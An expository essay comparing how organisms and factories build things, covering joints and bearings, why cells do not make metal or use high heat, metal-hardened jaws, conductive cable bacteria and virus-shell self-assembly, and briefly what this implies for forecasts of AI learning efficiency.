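# How growth, self-assembly and materials limit biological design, and whether the same limits apply to learning

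## Grown organisms and manufactured machines

Organisms and machines meet many of the same mechanical demands, such as carrying loads, storing energy and, in some cases, running, but they are made in very different ways. An organism grows as its cells divide, enlarge, move and secrete material, while the body they form stays alive. People manufacture a machine by making its parts separately, using equipment that is not part of the product, and then joining them. This difference affects design because furnaces and lathes can produce things that living cells cannot, while growing tissue can repair itself, which few machines can do.

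### A bearing and a knee

A human knee and an axle in a ball bearing both let one hard part move against another under load with little friction.

Most rolling bearings are made from one type of steel, with about 1 per cent carbon and 1.5 per cent chromium. *Steels for Bearings* (Bhadeshia, 2012) describes how they are made. Steelmakers cast the metal and then squeeze it into square billets, which breaks up the coarse cast structure and closes pores. They roll or draw the billets thinner, soften them with heat and cut them into lengths for the balls; the rings can start as hot-rolled tube. Manufacturers heat the shaped pieces at about 840 °C, typically for twenty minutes, then cool them suddenly in oil or a salt bath, which traps carbon inside the iron crystals and makes the steel very hard. They then reheat the pieces at about 160 °C and grind the rings to their final size and finish. Fitters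 sometimes warm the finished bearing to between 80 and 100 °C, so that it expands, slips over the shaft and grips it on cooling.

Purity matters as much as heat. Bhadeshia's *Study guide* puts the limit for oxygen in modern bearing steel below ten parts per million by weight, because cracks begin at oxide particles. Bhadeshia's *Bearing Steels* (2012) notes that a part made this way can survive stress pulses of 2 gigapascals, roughly 20,000 times atmospheric pressure, about half a million times a minute in an aero engine.

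In the early embryo, the cartilage of the future thigh and shin is one continuous piece with no knee joint. A band of tightly packed cells, the interzone, then forms where the joint will be. *Motion as Medicine*, a review of physical activity and joint pain, dates this in humans to around the sixth embryonic week. In *Synovial joint cavitation initiates with microcavities in interzone*, Kim, Koyama and colleagues (2022) collected mouse embryos at hourly intervals around the fifteenth day of development. Gaps one to three thousandths of a millimetre wide opened between the cells of the interzone, grew and apparently merged. Within twelve hours a single cavity separated the two future bones. Its walls were rough at first and smooth a day later. Part of the force that opens the cavity seems to come from hyaluronic acid, a long sugar molecule that soaks up water and swells. When the team deleted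 the gene for the main enzyme that makes it, the cavity opened late.

The animal then starts using the joint before the joint is fully formed. *Restoring articular cartilage* (Pueyo Moliner, Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes how the collagen fibres in the cartilage, which show little order at birth, rearrange as the young animal grows. Fibres near the surface come to lie parallel to it and resist sliding and pulling. Deeper fibres come to stand at right angles to the surface and anchor the cartilage to the bone.

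### How cells build and how factories build

Cells work in water, from molecules that reach them in solution, and at temperatures they can survive. Weinkamer and Fratzl, in *Solving conflicting functional requirements by hierarchical structuring*, name the moderate temperature as one limit on the chemical elements that organisms build with; metals occur in organisms mainly as ions, single charged atoms. Cells also have only a few operations for shaping a body, and every bone, leaf and eye forms through some sequence of them. Gilbert (2000), in *Developmental Constraints*, a chapter of a standard textbook, lists six: cells divide, grow, change shape, migrate, die and secrete the material around them.

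The cells that build a tissue also live inside it. A cubic centimetre of articular cartilage holds about four million cells, each embedded in material that it or its neighbours secreted. No blood vessels run through the tissue, so nutrients reach the cells by diffusion from the fluid in the joint. A drawback of this arrangement is that the collagen laid down during growth stays for life with little replacement, and after an injury the body fills the hole with a mechanically inferior kind of collagen, as Pueyo Moliner and colleagues report. The body must also keep working while it grows. A horse can run throughout its growth from foal to adult, even as its mass increases twentyfold.

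Fratzl and Weinkamer (2007), in *Nature's hierarchical materials*, compare genes to a recipe. Cells follow steps rather than a drawing of the finished part, and the result depends partly on the conditions they meet as they grow. A branch growing into the wind can turn out differently from one growing away from it, with no change in the genes. An engineer designs a part and then picks a steel for it, whereas a tree makes the wood and the branch in the same process, so the wood can vary from place to place according to the local load. At the smallest scale, much of the structure forms by self-assembly, in which molecules join into an ordered arrangement through their own random motion and mutual attraction.

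Nearly all of these conditions are absent in a factory. The tools are separate from the product and can be hotter, harder and heavier than anything in it. The parts of one machine can be made in places with incompatible conditions, such as a foundry and a clean room, and assembled only at the end. The steel in the bearing, for example, softens in prolonged service above about 200 °C, but the furnace that prepares it for hardening is far hotter than that. Cells can hardly use such a step, because what they are building is already functioning while they build it.

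Manufacturers can also test parts before use. They run bearings until the first sign of fatigue and quote the number of revolutions that 90 per cent of a group will complete. An embryo has no spare copies to test in this way. However, Fratzl and Weinkamer point out that a manufactured part has to meet every demand of its working life with its original design. Growth allows the body to replace fatigued material, thicken parts that carry more load than expected and heal fractures.

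### Three reasons why organisms lack a design

Although animals and machines are built in such different ways, animals lack some engineered designs for reasons unrelated to construction.

A *construction limit* applies where cells cannot build or maintain the design. For example, no living tissue could survive the furnace that prepares a bearing ring for hardening. A *selection limit* applies where cells could build the design but no series of useful intermediate steps leads to it. The giraffe has a nerve that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, cites this nerve as a case where evolution's blind search missed the better solution. *Lack of use* applies where the design would not help the organism in its environment. Mammals that live in water lack the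 neatly ordered collagen of land mammals' joints. Pueyo Moliner and colleagues think this is probably because these animals' joints no longer face the loads of life on land.

Gilbert instead separates physical constraints, which he says include the absence of wheels, from the construction rules of embryos and from historical constraints. The first two are mostly construction limits, while the third is closer to a selection limit. For example, the notochord, a stiff rod that is only a remnant in adult vertebrates, persists in their embryos because its signals determine where neighbouring tissue forms the neural tube, which develops into the brain and spinal cord. A lineage cannot easily lose a step that later steps depend on. Gilbert's scheme does not cover features that are missing because they would not be useful, which is reasonable in a chapter about development but would be a serious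 omission in a comparison with machines.

The absence of a design does not by itself show why it never evolved. Vertebrates have often evolved a longer upper arm bone but never two short ones end to end, although Gilbert can imagine advantages in such an arm. Cells may be unable to pattern it, the intermediate stages may be crippling, or the advantages may not be real. Gilbert favours the first explanation. He cites a mathematical model of limb formation and an experiment in which salamander limb buds were stunted with a drug that stops cell division and lost their digits in the order the model predicts. This is good evidence about digits but weaker evidence about an extra arm bone, which the experiment did not try to produce.

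### What a claim to outperform must state

The claim that a machine outperforms an organism has no definite meaning unless it specifies the performance measure, the test conditions, and which resources and drawbacks count.

Whether a manufactured bearing has less friction than a joint depends on the type of bearing. Friction is usually measured by the friction coefficient, the force that resists sliding or rolling divided by the force that presses the surfaces together. Pueyo Moliner and colleagues give a coefficient of 0.003 for joint cartilage in motion. The bearing maker JTEKT lists 0.0010 to 0.0015 for ordinary deep-groove ball bearings, which is a third to a half of the cartilage value, and 0.0025 to 0.0035 for one type of needle roller bearing, which is about the same as cartilage. For plain bearings, in which the surfaces slide as they do in a knee, it lists a normal range of 0.01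 to 0.02, at least three times the cartilage value. JTEKT's values hold only for steady running under normal conditions, with the right load, speed and lubricant.

The most careful comparison of this kind covers running. Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024), in *Why animals can outrun robots*, set the parts of running animals against the parts of running robots, one measure at a time. For runners above about a kilogram, some of their results are these:

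| Measure | Ahead | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Energy delivered per unit mass of fuel | Animal fat | More than 2 times combustion engines, 50 times batteries |
| Speed of refuelling | Fuel tank | About 10 times digestion or battery charging |
| Stiffness for a given density | Carbon fibre | 3 to 5 times bone, insect cuticle, aluminium or steel |
| Strength for a given density | Carbon fibre | About 10 times the same materials, with steel last |
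| Peak torque per unit mass | Muscle | Up to 5 times motors without gearing; high-ratio gearing can close the gap |
| Power per unit mass | Electric motors | 10 times muscle or more, at peak |

Muscle and motor swap ranks between the last two rows, although they do the same job in both. Relative to its density, steel is no stronger than bone, even though it is the obvious example of engineering's advantage. A designer who cared only about a strut's thickness, not its weight, would use a different measure and could rank the materials differently.

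Comparisons between animals and machines depend on the test conditions as much as on what is measured. Ranger, a walking robot, covered 65 kilometres in 31 hours on one battery charge, using half as much energy as a walking human to move a given weight a given distance. But the track was smooth, and a small stone could have brought the robot down. An average person also carries enough fat to keep walking long after such a battery is flat. Engineering has a clearer advantage in jumping. A robot from Elliot Hawkes's group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, jumped about 32.9 metres, more than 14 times as high as any animal has managed, according to Quanta Magazine's *Record-Breaking Robot Highlights How Animals Excel at Jumping* (2022). Burden and colleagues nevertheless wrote two years later that animals still out-jump legged robots of similar mass. The two statements probably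 concern different machines, because their review covers only legged runners and technology already built into them.

Comparisons between organisms and machines most often leave out the resources needed to build them. Burden and colleagues divide a motor's power by the mass of the motor and its transmission, which is the right calculation for someone building a leg but excludes the factory that made the motor. An animal has no separate factory. As they note, it must grow from a single cell, repair its own body and contain all the machinery it needs to reproduce. A muscle's power per kilogram therefore comes from tissue that also builds and maintains itself, which a motor doesn't do. It is unclear how large a correction this difference requires. The factory's share may be small when spread over millions of motors, and an animal's body mass also excludes the mother and food supply it depends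 on. But anyone asking whether cells are poor builders, rather than which actuator to buy, has to specify how much of what produces and sustains each system to count.

Even a fair comparison of parts may not predict how whole animals and robots compare. Engineered parts match or exceed biological ones on most of the measures in the review, but animals outperform robots in range, agility and the ability to maintain both over rough ground or after an injury. Burden and colleagues attribute this to integration, or how well the parts fit together. They reach this explanation by elimination, and support it with a thought experiment about a runner built from the best biological and engineered parts, which they suspect would still lose to an animal. Nobody has built such a runner, so the explanation remains a conjecture, although the performance gap is well documented.

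### Why the comparison matters for AI

An artificial neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another, much as the strength of a synapse does between two nerve cells. A learning rule is the procedure that decides how each weight changes with experience. Some forecasts of AI progress depend on how far learning algorithms could improve on the brain's. Forethought, for example, allows for a further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in the efficiency of learning beyond what a human achieves in a lifetime, though it acknowledges a fair amount of guesswork. Part of that allowance rests on physical constraints on brain tissue that computers do not share, and part on the blind evolutionary search that produced the giraffe's nerve. Engineers do not have to grow their machines and have made stiffer struts and more powerful actuators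 than biology has, so by analogy they may be able to make better learners too. The analogy holds only if growth restricts the brain's learning rule as well as the tissue that carries it out.

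## Why organisms do not build with metal or high heat

Living things contain a good deal of metal, but almost all of it is ions, atoms that have lost one or more electrons. According to *Cell-specific copper dyshomeostasis mechanism in Alzheimer’s disease*, about a third of all enzymes need a metal to work, most often zinc, iron or copper. The atoms in solid metal instead share their outer electrons throughout the piece. These shared electrons carry electric current and hold the atoms together without tying any atom to a particular neighbour, so layers of atoms can slide past each other and the metal bends before it breaks.

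In *Nature's Swell, But Is It Worth Copying?* (2003), the biologist Steven Vogel noted that every cell has enzymes for handling metal atoms and that metal salts harden many structures. Yet he knew of no metallic material in any organism. Some bacteria leave specks of metal behind, but biologists know of no organism that builds with metal in bulk.

### What an animal could gain from metal

*Why are your bones not made of steel?* (Materials Today, 2010) argues that animals would benefit from metal bones. Bone breaks at a tensile stress of about 150 megapascals, after stretching by 2 per cent. Alloy steels can be ten times better on both measures and on resistance to cracking. Because an animal has to carry its skeleton, the article also compares tubes of equal length, diameter and weight. The stress in a titanium-alloy tube would be about 1.3 times that in a bone, but the alloy is five times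 as strong, so the margin of safety would be nearly four times as large.

The case for iron is weaker. Burden and colleagues ranked steel below bone in strength relative to density, though the comparison depends on the grade of steel. Soft, unalloyed iron breaks at roughly 300 megapascals, only twice the stress that breaks bone, and is about four times as dense. An animal that made its skeleton from plain iron might therefore have a weaker skeleton for the same weight, and would benefit only if it could also alloy and harden the iron. This reasoning applies to large bones. At the tip of a tooth or claw, hardness matters much more than weight, so lack of usefulness is a poor explanation for the absence of metal there.

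### The energy to make iron

Most iron in the Earth's crust is combined with oxygen. Separating the two in ordinary iron oxide takes at least 371 kilojoules per mole of iron, or 6.6 megajoules per kilogram. Glucose releases about 15.9 megajoules of usable energy per kilogram when it reacts with oxygen, so 0.42 kilograms of glucose could supply enough energy to produce a kilogram of iron if none were wasted. An animal that wasted two thirds of the energy would need about 1.3 kilograms of glucose. An adult human skeleton weighs around 10 kilograms. Producing the same weight of iron at that efficiency would take about 200 megajoules, the energy in about three weeks of an adult's food, and a child could spread this over years of growth.

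Cells already drive reactions that need similar amounts of energy. Plants store about 480 kilojoules for each mole of carbon dioxide they turn into sugar, which is more than the energy needed to produce a mole of iron.

Materials Today also concludes that energy is no obstacle, but its argument is faulty. It compares the activation energies for oxidising and reducing iron, 30 to 60 kilojoules per mole, with the 57 kilojoules per mole from ATP, the molecule that delivers energy around the cell. Activation energy is the barrier a reaction must cross, and it affects how fast the reaction runs, not how much net energy it requires. At 57 kilojoules per mole of ATP, a cell would have to use six or seven ATP molecules for every atom of iron. A cell could supply that much, but the article implies that one molecule per atom would be enough.

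### Why iron tends to dissolve in a cell

A cell may have enough total energy to make metallic iron but still be unable to use it for that. To turn iron ions into metal, the cell needs a donor that can give them electrons.

Chemists measure how readily a substance accepts electrons by its *reduction potential*, a voltage relative to a standard hydrogen electrode. Left to themselves, electrons pass from the substance with the lower (more negative) potential to the one with the higher. A donor can therefore make a metal only if its own potential lies below the metal's. For iron the standard value is −0.44 volts, but the standard conditions assume a mole of dissolved iron in every litre, vastly more than a cell contains. The Nernst equation corrects for this:

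E = E° + (0.059 / n) × log₁₀(c)

Here E° is the standard potential in volts, n is the number of electrons that each ion takes up, and c is the concentration of free ions in moles per litre. An iron ion takes up two electrons, so every tenfold dilution lowers the potential by about 0.03 volts. At a millionth of a mole per litre, the potential is −0.62 volts. NADH, a molecule that carries electrons from food to many of the cell's reactions, has a potential of −0.32 volts. Moving electrons from NADH to iron would therefore require energy, because iron's potential is 0.3 volts lower. In a cell that contained a grain of iron, electrons would tend to flow the other way, and the iron would dissolve as it lost them.

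The same calculation for other metals divides them into two groups:

| Metal | Standard potential (volts) | At one micromole of free ions per litre | Above NADH (−0.32)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | +1.50 | +1.38 | Yes |
| Silver | +0.80 | +0.44 | Yes |
| Copper | +0.34 | +0.16 | Yes |
| Nickel | −0.26 | −0.43 | No |
| Iron | −0.44 | −0.62 | No |
| Zinc | −0.76 | −0.94 | No |
| Aluminium | −1.66 | −1.78 | No |

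Proteins that bind the ions lower these values further, because they leave fewer ions free. Water also corrodes iron, even without oxygen. At neutral pH, water accepts electrons at −0.41 volts, so iron slowly gives up electrons to it, producing hydrogen gas. Oxygen accepts electrons far more readily, at about +0.8 volts.

An article in Materials Today argues that there is no fundamental reason why an animal could not make steel. It points out that the iron in haemoglobin changes oxidation state as blood takes up and releases oxygen, but that iron remains an ion throughout and never comes near the metallic state. Photosynthesis supports the claim better. Light raises electrons in chlorophyll to a potential of around −1.2 volts, low enough to reduce iron ions to metal, although the electrons pass within a tiny fraction of a second to carriers with higher potentials. An enzyme that diverted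 some of them to iron before water or another molecule took them would break no law of chemistry, but biologists know of no enzyme that does this.

Hip implants made of stainless steel, titanium alloy or cobalt-chromium resist corrosion for years in the wet, salty interior of the body because a thin film of oxide seals their surface. The film forms from chromium in stainless steel and cobalt-chromium, and from titanium in titanium alloy. Chromium and titanium are harder to reduce from their oxides than iron is, so a cell could avoid corrosion only by carrying out a more difficult reduction.

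Ordinary metabolism supplies electrons at a low enough potential to turn dissolved copper, silver and gold into metal. Several kinds of bacteria do this with gold or silver, producing metal particles usually far too small to see, and in some cases this seems to protect them from the toxic ions. The chemistry of these metals in water therefore does not explain why no organism builds with them.

### Heat, and ways around it

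Factories use heat for several processes that are hard to carry out without it. Melting frees atoms from their fixed positions so that the material can fill a mould; iron melts at 1,538 °C and silicon at 1,414 °C. In sintering, manufacturers press a powder into shape and heat it below its melting point, typically to 1,100 to 1,300 °C for iron, until atoms move across the points of contact and the grains fuse. Quenching hardens a hot part, such as a bearing ring, by cooling it suddenly. To make silicon for computer chips, manufacturers dip a small seed crystal into molten silicon and draw it slowly upwards. The liquid freezes onto the seed in the same atomic pattern, forming one large crystal without the internal boundaries that would disturb a current.

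No known organism grows above 122 °C. JAMSTEC's *Extending a Record of Upper Temperature Limit for Life* (2008), a press release from Japan's marine research agency, reports that Ken Takai grew a methane-producing microbe from a hydrothermal field in the Indian Ocean at that temperature. The previous reproducible record was 113 °C, though there was one report of growth at 121 °C. The microbe reached 122 °C only under pressure like that of the deep sea, about 200 atmospheres. At about four atmospheres, it stopped growing at 116 °C.

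*The Adaptability of Life on Earth and the Diversity of Planetary Habitats* reports that one microbe survives 130 °C. It argues that undiscovered organisms are unlikely to survive much higher temperatures because DNA falls apart in water above about 150 °C. ATP and some amino acids also break down quickly in the heat, though a cell might conceivably replace them fast enough. The furnace that heats a bearing ring for quenching is about 700 °C hotter than the highest temperature at which any known organism can grow.

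Some organisms live near sources of high heat, such as deep-sea vents, for which *Living at the Extremes* gives temperatures of up to 495 °C. Some biological materials can also withstand more heat than the cells that make them. *In situ microscopic observation of chitin and fungal cells* reports that two kinds of fungus kept their shape in water above 200 °C, apparently because of the chitin in their cell walls. However, cells cannot work on the materials they make at such temperatures.

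Electroplating is a serious objection to the idea that organisms lack metal because they lack furnaces. Platers pass a current through a solution of metal ions, which gain electrons at a surface and build up as solid metal, often near room temperature. Chip manufacturers lay down copper wiring this way, and platers can deposit iron too. Some processes need no outside current, because a dissolved chemical supplies the electrons. In a school experiment, glucose gives electrons to silver ions, which form a mirror on the inside of a glass flask. According to Materials Today, smelters use high temperatures because atoms move slowly through solids, whereas bodies assemble their materials from molecules in solution.

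Electroplating uses voltage instead of heat to make solid metal. An electric eel can discharge hundreds of volts by stacking thousands of cells in series, but its current consists of ions moving through water, and it has no solid conductor to deliver electrons to a growing metal surface. Electroplating also cannot replace every use of heat. A plater can vary the hardness of a deposit by changing the bath and the current, but hardening carbon steel by quenching still requires a furnace. Aluminium and silicon cannot be plated from water, because the water takes the electrons first.

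Organisms also make glass and ceramics without high heat. Glassmakers melt sand at around 1,500 °C, while single-celled algae called diatoms build glass shells from silica dissolved in the water around them. One deep-sea sponge grows a glass rod up to three metres long at a few degrees above freezing. Mother-of-pearl, which molluscs make from plates of a chalky mineral with thin layers of protein between them, takes far more energy to break than the mineral alone. In a review for *Science*, Meyers and colleagues found many strong and tough structures that organisms make from weak or brittle ingredients under mild conditions.

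These examples show that hard materials do not always require heat, but the organisms that make them do not have to chemically reduce anything. Silicon is already bound to oxygen when a sponge takes it up, and it stays that way in the finished glass. Chips require elemental silicon, and silicon is harder to separate from oxygen than iron is.

### Supply, toxicity and repair

A litre of seawater contains about 400 milligrams of calcium but usually well under a microgram of iron, because oxygen turns dissolved iron into rust-like particles that settle out. An adult human body holds about a kilogram of calcium and 4 grams of iron. A 10-kilogram iron skeleton would need 2,500 times as much iron as the body contains. An animal could gather that much over years, since iron-bearing rock and soil are plentiful, but bone's main ingredients are much easier to get.

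The scaly-foot snail, which lives at hot vents in the Indian Ocean, shows how much local supply can matter. It carries iron sulphides on its shell and the scales of its foot. Snails of the same species at a vent with less iron lack this coating and appear to live normally.

Metal ions can also be poisonous. Copper and iron are useful in enzymes because they gain and lose electrons easily, but the same property makes them dangerous when no protein controls them. *Oxidative stress and inflammation in neurodegenerative disorders* describes how free copper drives the formation of hydroxyl radicals, molecular fragments that damage almost anything they touch. A copper bone that corroded even slightly would keep releasing copper ions into the surrounding tissue. But toxicity depends on how much of the metal is free, and some worms have copper in their jaws without evident harm.

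Metal's inability to heal is a weaker objection to metal skeletons than it first appears, because titanium alloy would hardly need mending. It can withstand repeated stresses of about 500 megapascals, more than five times the stress it would bear as a bone. Bone depends on living cells that continually mend small cracks. Without them, people's bones would fail from repeated loading within a few years, according to an estimate in Materials Today. A metal skeleton would still have to grow while the animal was using it, but mollusc shells show that an animal can enlarge a rigid, non-living part by adding material at its edge.

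### Metal in jaws and teeth

Many animals do use metals, in the form of ions or minerals, to harden small, sharp parts. Vogel describes two groups of marine worms with fang-like jaws that contain zinc in one group and copper in the other, with more of the metal towards the tip. In one of the worms with copper, the jaw is stiffest in the middle and softer at the surface, so a crack is less likely to start when the worm bites on gravel. *Zinc accumulation in the jaw of Nereis aibuhitensis* notes that some of the copper in such jaws forms atacamite, a mineral made of copper, chlorine, oxygen and hydrogen.

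Schofield, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *The homogenous alternative to biomineralization*, measured zinc- and manganese-rich tools from an ant, a spider, a scorpion and a worm. Most of their properties fell between those of unreinforced and mineralised tools. Some tools were as hard as calcified salmon teeth and crab claws, and most resisted abrasion better. National Geographic reported that the metal atoms are spread singly through the protein. How the atoms harden the protein is uncertain, but Schofield suggests, in The Conversation's *Zinc infused proteins are the secret that allows scorpions spiders and ants*, that a small fraction of the zinc may form bridges between proteins and stiffen them like crossbeams in a building.

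Nautilus' *These Ancient Sea Worms Have “Biometal” Jaws* (2026) reports on a worm whose jaws are about as hard as copper or silver. Researchers made thousands of microscopic dents in the jaws and found that smaller volumes were harder to dent, as in crystalline metals. But the material's elasticity also changed with the size of the dent, which is more typical of glassy plastics. The jaw consists of protein and metal ions, so the term "bio-metal" is misleading if it suggests that the worm makes metal. Pure copper and silver are also soft for metals, so a jaw that matches them is still much softer than hardened steel.

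Chitons, marine molluscs that scrape algae from rocks, cap their teeth with magnetite, a magnetic iron oxide. Its hardness is around 10 gigapascals, two to three times that of human tooth enamel and higher than the roughly 7 or 8 of bearing steel. Chitons therefore get a cutting edge harder than steel without reducing the oxide to metal, as a smelter would. Magnetite is brittle and would make a poor beam, but it is good enough for teeth.

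### A living wire

Cable bacteria are the closest known biological equivalent of electrical wiring. They live in mud as filaments up to several centimetres long, each a chain of many cells. Cells deep in the mud take electrons from sulphide, cells near the surface pass electrons to oxygen, and a current runs along the filament between them. According to *Pullulan Coating Preserves High Conductivity in Cable Bacteria Wires*, the current flows through parallel fibres about 50 nanometres thick, and one large species has around 60 of them.

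In *The organo-metal-like nature of long-range conduction in cable bacteria*, Pankratov, Hidalgo Martinez and colleagues (2024) found a median conductivity of 27 siemens per centimetre in the bacteria's fibres, with a range from 2 to 564. Chains of iron-bearing proteins, the other well-studied biological conductors, have conductivities below 0.05. Copper's is about 600,000, roughly a thousand times the highest value measured in the fibres.

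The fibres depend on nickel bound to sulphur. This was surprising because, as Boschker, Cook and colleagues (2021) noted in *Efficient long-range conduction in cable bacteria through nickel protein wires*, nickel was known at the active centre of only nine enzymes, none of them involved in electron transport. Meysman, Smets and colleagues (2025) later worked out much of the structure in *A hierarchical nickel organic framework confers high conductivity over long distances*. Each fibre contains a bundle of intertwined ribbons, and each ribbon is a stack of flat molecules in which sulphur-bearing organic groups link the nickel atoms.

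The ribbons are only about 1.4 nanometres across and fill a small part of the fibre, so each must conduct much better than the fibre as a whole. The team estimates a ribbon's conductivity at 150 to 15,000 siemens per centimetre, according to The Debrief's *Scientists Discover Bacteria Growing Microscopic “Electrical Wires” With Extraordinary Conductivity*, but nobody has yet measured a single ribbon. Even the top of that range is about a fortieth of copper's conductivity.

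In most biological conductors an electron hops between metal atoms less than 2 nanometres apart. Hopping could explain the cable bacteria's conductivity only if each hop covered more than 10 nanometres, which suggests that electrons spread over several molecules at once. Russell, Zwijnenburg and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by calculation in *Model Structures and Electron Transfer Properties of Conductive Nickel-Organic Nanoribbons*. An electron slightly distorts the molecule it sits on, and the distortion tends to trap it there. If the coupling between neighbouring molecules exceeds half the energy of that distortion, the electron can spread out and move more freely.

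Several of the modelled stacks passed this test. The most stable one had strong coupling between only some neighbours, while the next most stable had an unbroken path. The researchers suggest that the protein around the ribbons, which their calculations left out, might favour the better conductor. The electron states most relevant to conduction lay mostly on the organic groups, with little or no contribution from nickel, so in this respect the ribbon is closer to an organic semiconductor than to a strip of nickel.

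How the cell assembles the ribbons is largely unknown, according to the European Union's research database CORDIS. Still, the bacteria grow a solid conductor in cold mud without reducing nickel to metal. Growth therefore does not rule out electronic wiring, although animal nerves have nothing like it and signal far more slowly than a wire.

### Which explanation fits which metal

Cells do not build with metallic iron mainly because its low reduction potential makes it hard to produce in water, and because it corrodes once made. Hardened steel also requires heat, but iron itself does not, since platers deposit it cold. Zinc, aluminium, titanium and elemental silicon have even lower reduction potentials, so they are harder still to produce in water. These are all construction limits for cells with any known chemistry, and it is hard to imagine a water-based chemistry that would remove them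 for aluminium, titanium or silicon.

Nickel is a borderline case. NADH falls only about 0.1 volts short of reducing it to metal, and some other electron carriers in cells come close to the required potential. Nickel's scarcity probably matters as much as its chemistry in explaining why organisms don't build with the metal. Cable bacteria make a useful conductor with very little nickel.

Neither electron supply nor heat rules out gold, silver or copper. Gold and silver are too rare for an organism to collect in bulk. Copper is more common, but soft copper breaks at little more than 200 megapascals and is over four times as dense as bone, so it would make a poor skeleton even if it were harmless. The absence of copper wire is harder to explain. Such wire would conduct far better than anything an organism is known to make, a thin strand would need little metal, and cells can supply electrons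 at a suitable potential. Copper ions are toxic, but an insulating sheath might contain them. Either no series of useful steps leads to such a wire, or cells cannot lay down continuous metal in the right place, and the evidence so far does not show which.

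## Self-assembly and the strength of biological materials

Organisms build mainly from proteins, sugars and minerals. Many of the proteins self-assemble, which depends on weak bonds. Many tissues form stronger bonds once their parts are in place, and a few biological materials are about as strong as the best engineered fibres, although some writers attribute the softness of flesh, compared with steel or diamond, to the weak bonds used in self-assembly.

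### How proteins find their places

Biologists have studied self-assembly most closely in virus shells, hollow containers that form from many copies of one or a few proteins. These copies, called subunits, drift through the cell's water and collide at random. In most collisions, the subunits meet at the wrong angle and don't bind. When matching patches meet, they stick briefly. According to *Nonequilibrium self-assembly dynamics of icosahedral viral capsids packaging genome or polyelectrolyte*, the attraction comes mostly from water-repelling patches, while electric charge pushes the subunits apart. A badly placed subunit touches its neighbours at few points and soon shakes loose, while a well-placed one gains contacts as more subunits arrive and becomes harder to dislodge.

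Asor, Loewenthal and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular-level observation of the self-assembly of a virus-like particle*, watched single shells form. Each shell, a possible carrier for vaccines, is an engineered cage of twenty identical protein blocks with twelve five-sided faces. The team tethered some blocks to a flat membrane and weighed each growing cluster by the light it scattered. Two joined blocks separated after 0.65 seconds on average. Once five blocks had closed into a ring, each had two neighbours holding it, and the team saw no disassembly in any of the 25 shells it followed from that stage. To close the next face, three more blocks had to arrive before any of them left. Most later faces needed only two and closed sooner. Whole shells took 10 to 40 minutes to form, depending on how many free blocks the water contained.

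Shells formed at concentrations far too low for pairs of blocks to stay together, because each block in a finished shell is held by three contacts. These shells were empty, but many viruses assemble around their genetic material, which may change the steps of assembly.

### Why correction by release needs weak bonds

How long a bond lasts depends on how its energy compares with thermal energy, RT, the typical energy of random molecular motion. At body temperature RT is about 2.6 kilojoules per mole. A rough formula gives the average wait before a bond breaks by itself:

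waiting time = t₀ × exp(E / RT)

Here E is the energy it takes to break the bond, and t₀, about 10⁻¹² seconds, is roughly the time of one molecular vibration. Each vibration is in effect one attempt to escape, and the exponential is the average number of attempts before one succeeds. Modest differences in energy therefore produce enormous differences in time:

| Bond | Energy (RT) | Energy (kJ per mole) | Average wait |
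|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly fitting contact | 15 | 39 | 3 microseconds |
| Well-fitting contact | 20 | 52 | Half a millisecond |
| Stronger contact | 30 | 77 | 10 seconds |
| Two 20 RT contacts that must break together | 40 | 103 | Nearly 3 days |
| Carbon-carbon bond | 134 | 346 | About 10⁴⁶ seconds |

A carbon-carbon bond is covalent, which means that the two atoms share electrons. An enzyme can cut such a bond, but body heat alone would typically take longer than the age of the universe, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, to break it. A subunit attached this way would stay wherever it first stuck. With weaker contacts of 15 to 20 RT, a misplaced subunit leaves within about a millisecond, usually before others can trap it, while a correctly placed one with two good contacts can stay for days.

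The formula is only a guide. For the contacts that Asor and colleagues timed, it gives an energy of about 27 RT, which is probably too high, because a large protein has to push through water and so leaves more slowly than a small molecule. *Assembly and Maturation of a T = 4 Quasi-Equivalent Virus* (Kearney and Johnson, 2014) gives a much lower figure for virus subunits, 2 to 4 times thermal energy. This figure appears to be the net advantage of staying bound, after allowing for the freedom a subunit gains by leaving, whereas E is the whole barrier to escape.

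Simulations suggest that the useful range of bond strengths is narrow. In *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order* (2024), raising the bond strength by about 5 per cent made a structure grow faster but left errors in most of its rows. In *Role of reversibility in viral capsid growth* (2008), partial shells of many sizes were more likely to lose a piece than to gain one in the run that produced the largest number of complete shells. When the attraction was about 15 per cent weaker than in that run, almost nothing grew.

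Bonds that are too strong cause two kinds of failure. According to *Modeling Viral Capsid Assembly* (2013), a review, new subunits can arrive before strained or misplaced ones have time to rearrange, which produces malformed shells. Too many shells can also start at once and use up the subunits before any shell is complete. *Molecular basis for protein–protein interactions* reports that weak bonds help to avoid this.

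*Molecular dynamics study of T=3 capsid assembly* (2017) reports that reversible bonds make assembly more efficient. Some early simulations had made every bond permanent because breakage seemed likely to waste time. The paper adds that the effect has no counterpart at larger scales, where random motion is too weak to matter; a misplaced bolt in a factory, for example, stays misplaced until somebody removes it.

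Cells can also build accurately with strong bonds, but this requires elaborate machinery and a supply of energy. The enzyme that copies DNA cuts out most of the wrong letters it has just attached. The ribosome, which links amino acids into proteins, checks the carrier of each amino acid by weak pairing before it makes the covalent bond. A misplaced subunit in a virus shell, by contrast, detaches without such help.

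### Adding strong bonds after assembly

A virus shell has to survive outside the cell, where weak contacts between its subunits may not be enough to hold it together. Kearney and Johnson describe an insect virus whose shell assembles loosely and locks later. Its 240 subunits first form a shell 48 nanometres wide. When the infected cell begins to die, its interior becomes acidic, and the shell shrinks to 41 nanometres. For the first few minutes, the shell can expand again if the acidity falls. Then the subunits begin to cut their own protein chains at one site, and once about a tenth of them have done so, the shell stays compact.

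HK97, a virus that infects bacteria, uses covalent bonds instead. *Protein chainmail variants in dsDNA viruses* describes how its 420 subunits form rings linked like chainmail. According to *A new topology of the HK97-like fold revealed in Bordetella bacteriophage*, the links form only after the shell has assembled. They help the shell hold tightly packed DNA under pressure. *Keeping It Together*, a review of virus shells, compares this pressure to that in a champagne bottle.

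Such links probably evolved more than once, but they are an exception among viruses of this kind, as *Cryo-EM structure of bacteriophage Nocturne116* notes. A related virus, lambda, strengthens its shell with a "cement" protein, which attaches by weak contacts. Without this protein, the shell breaks down as DNA enters. Additional weak bonds can therefore do the same job as the links.

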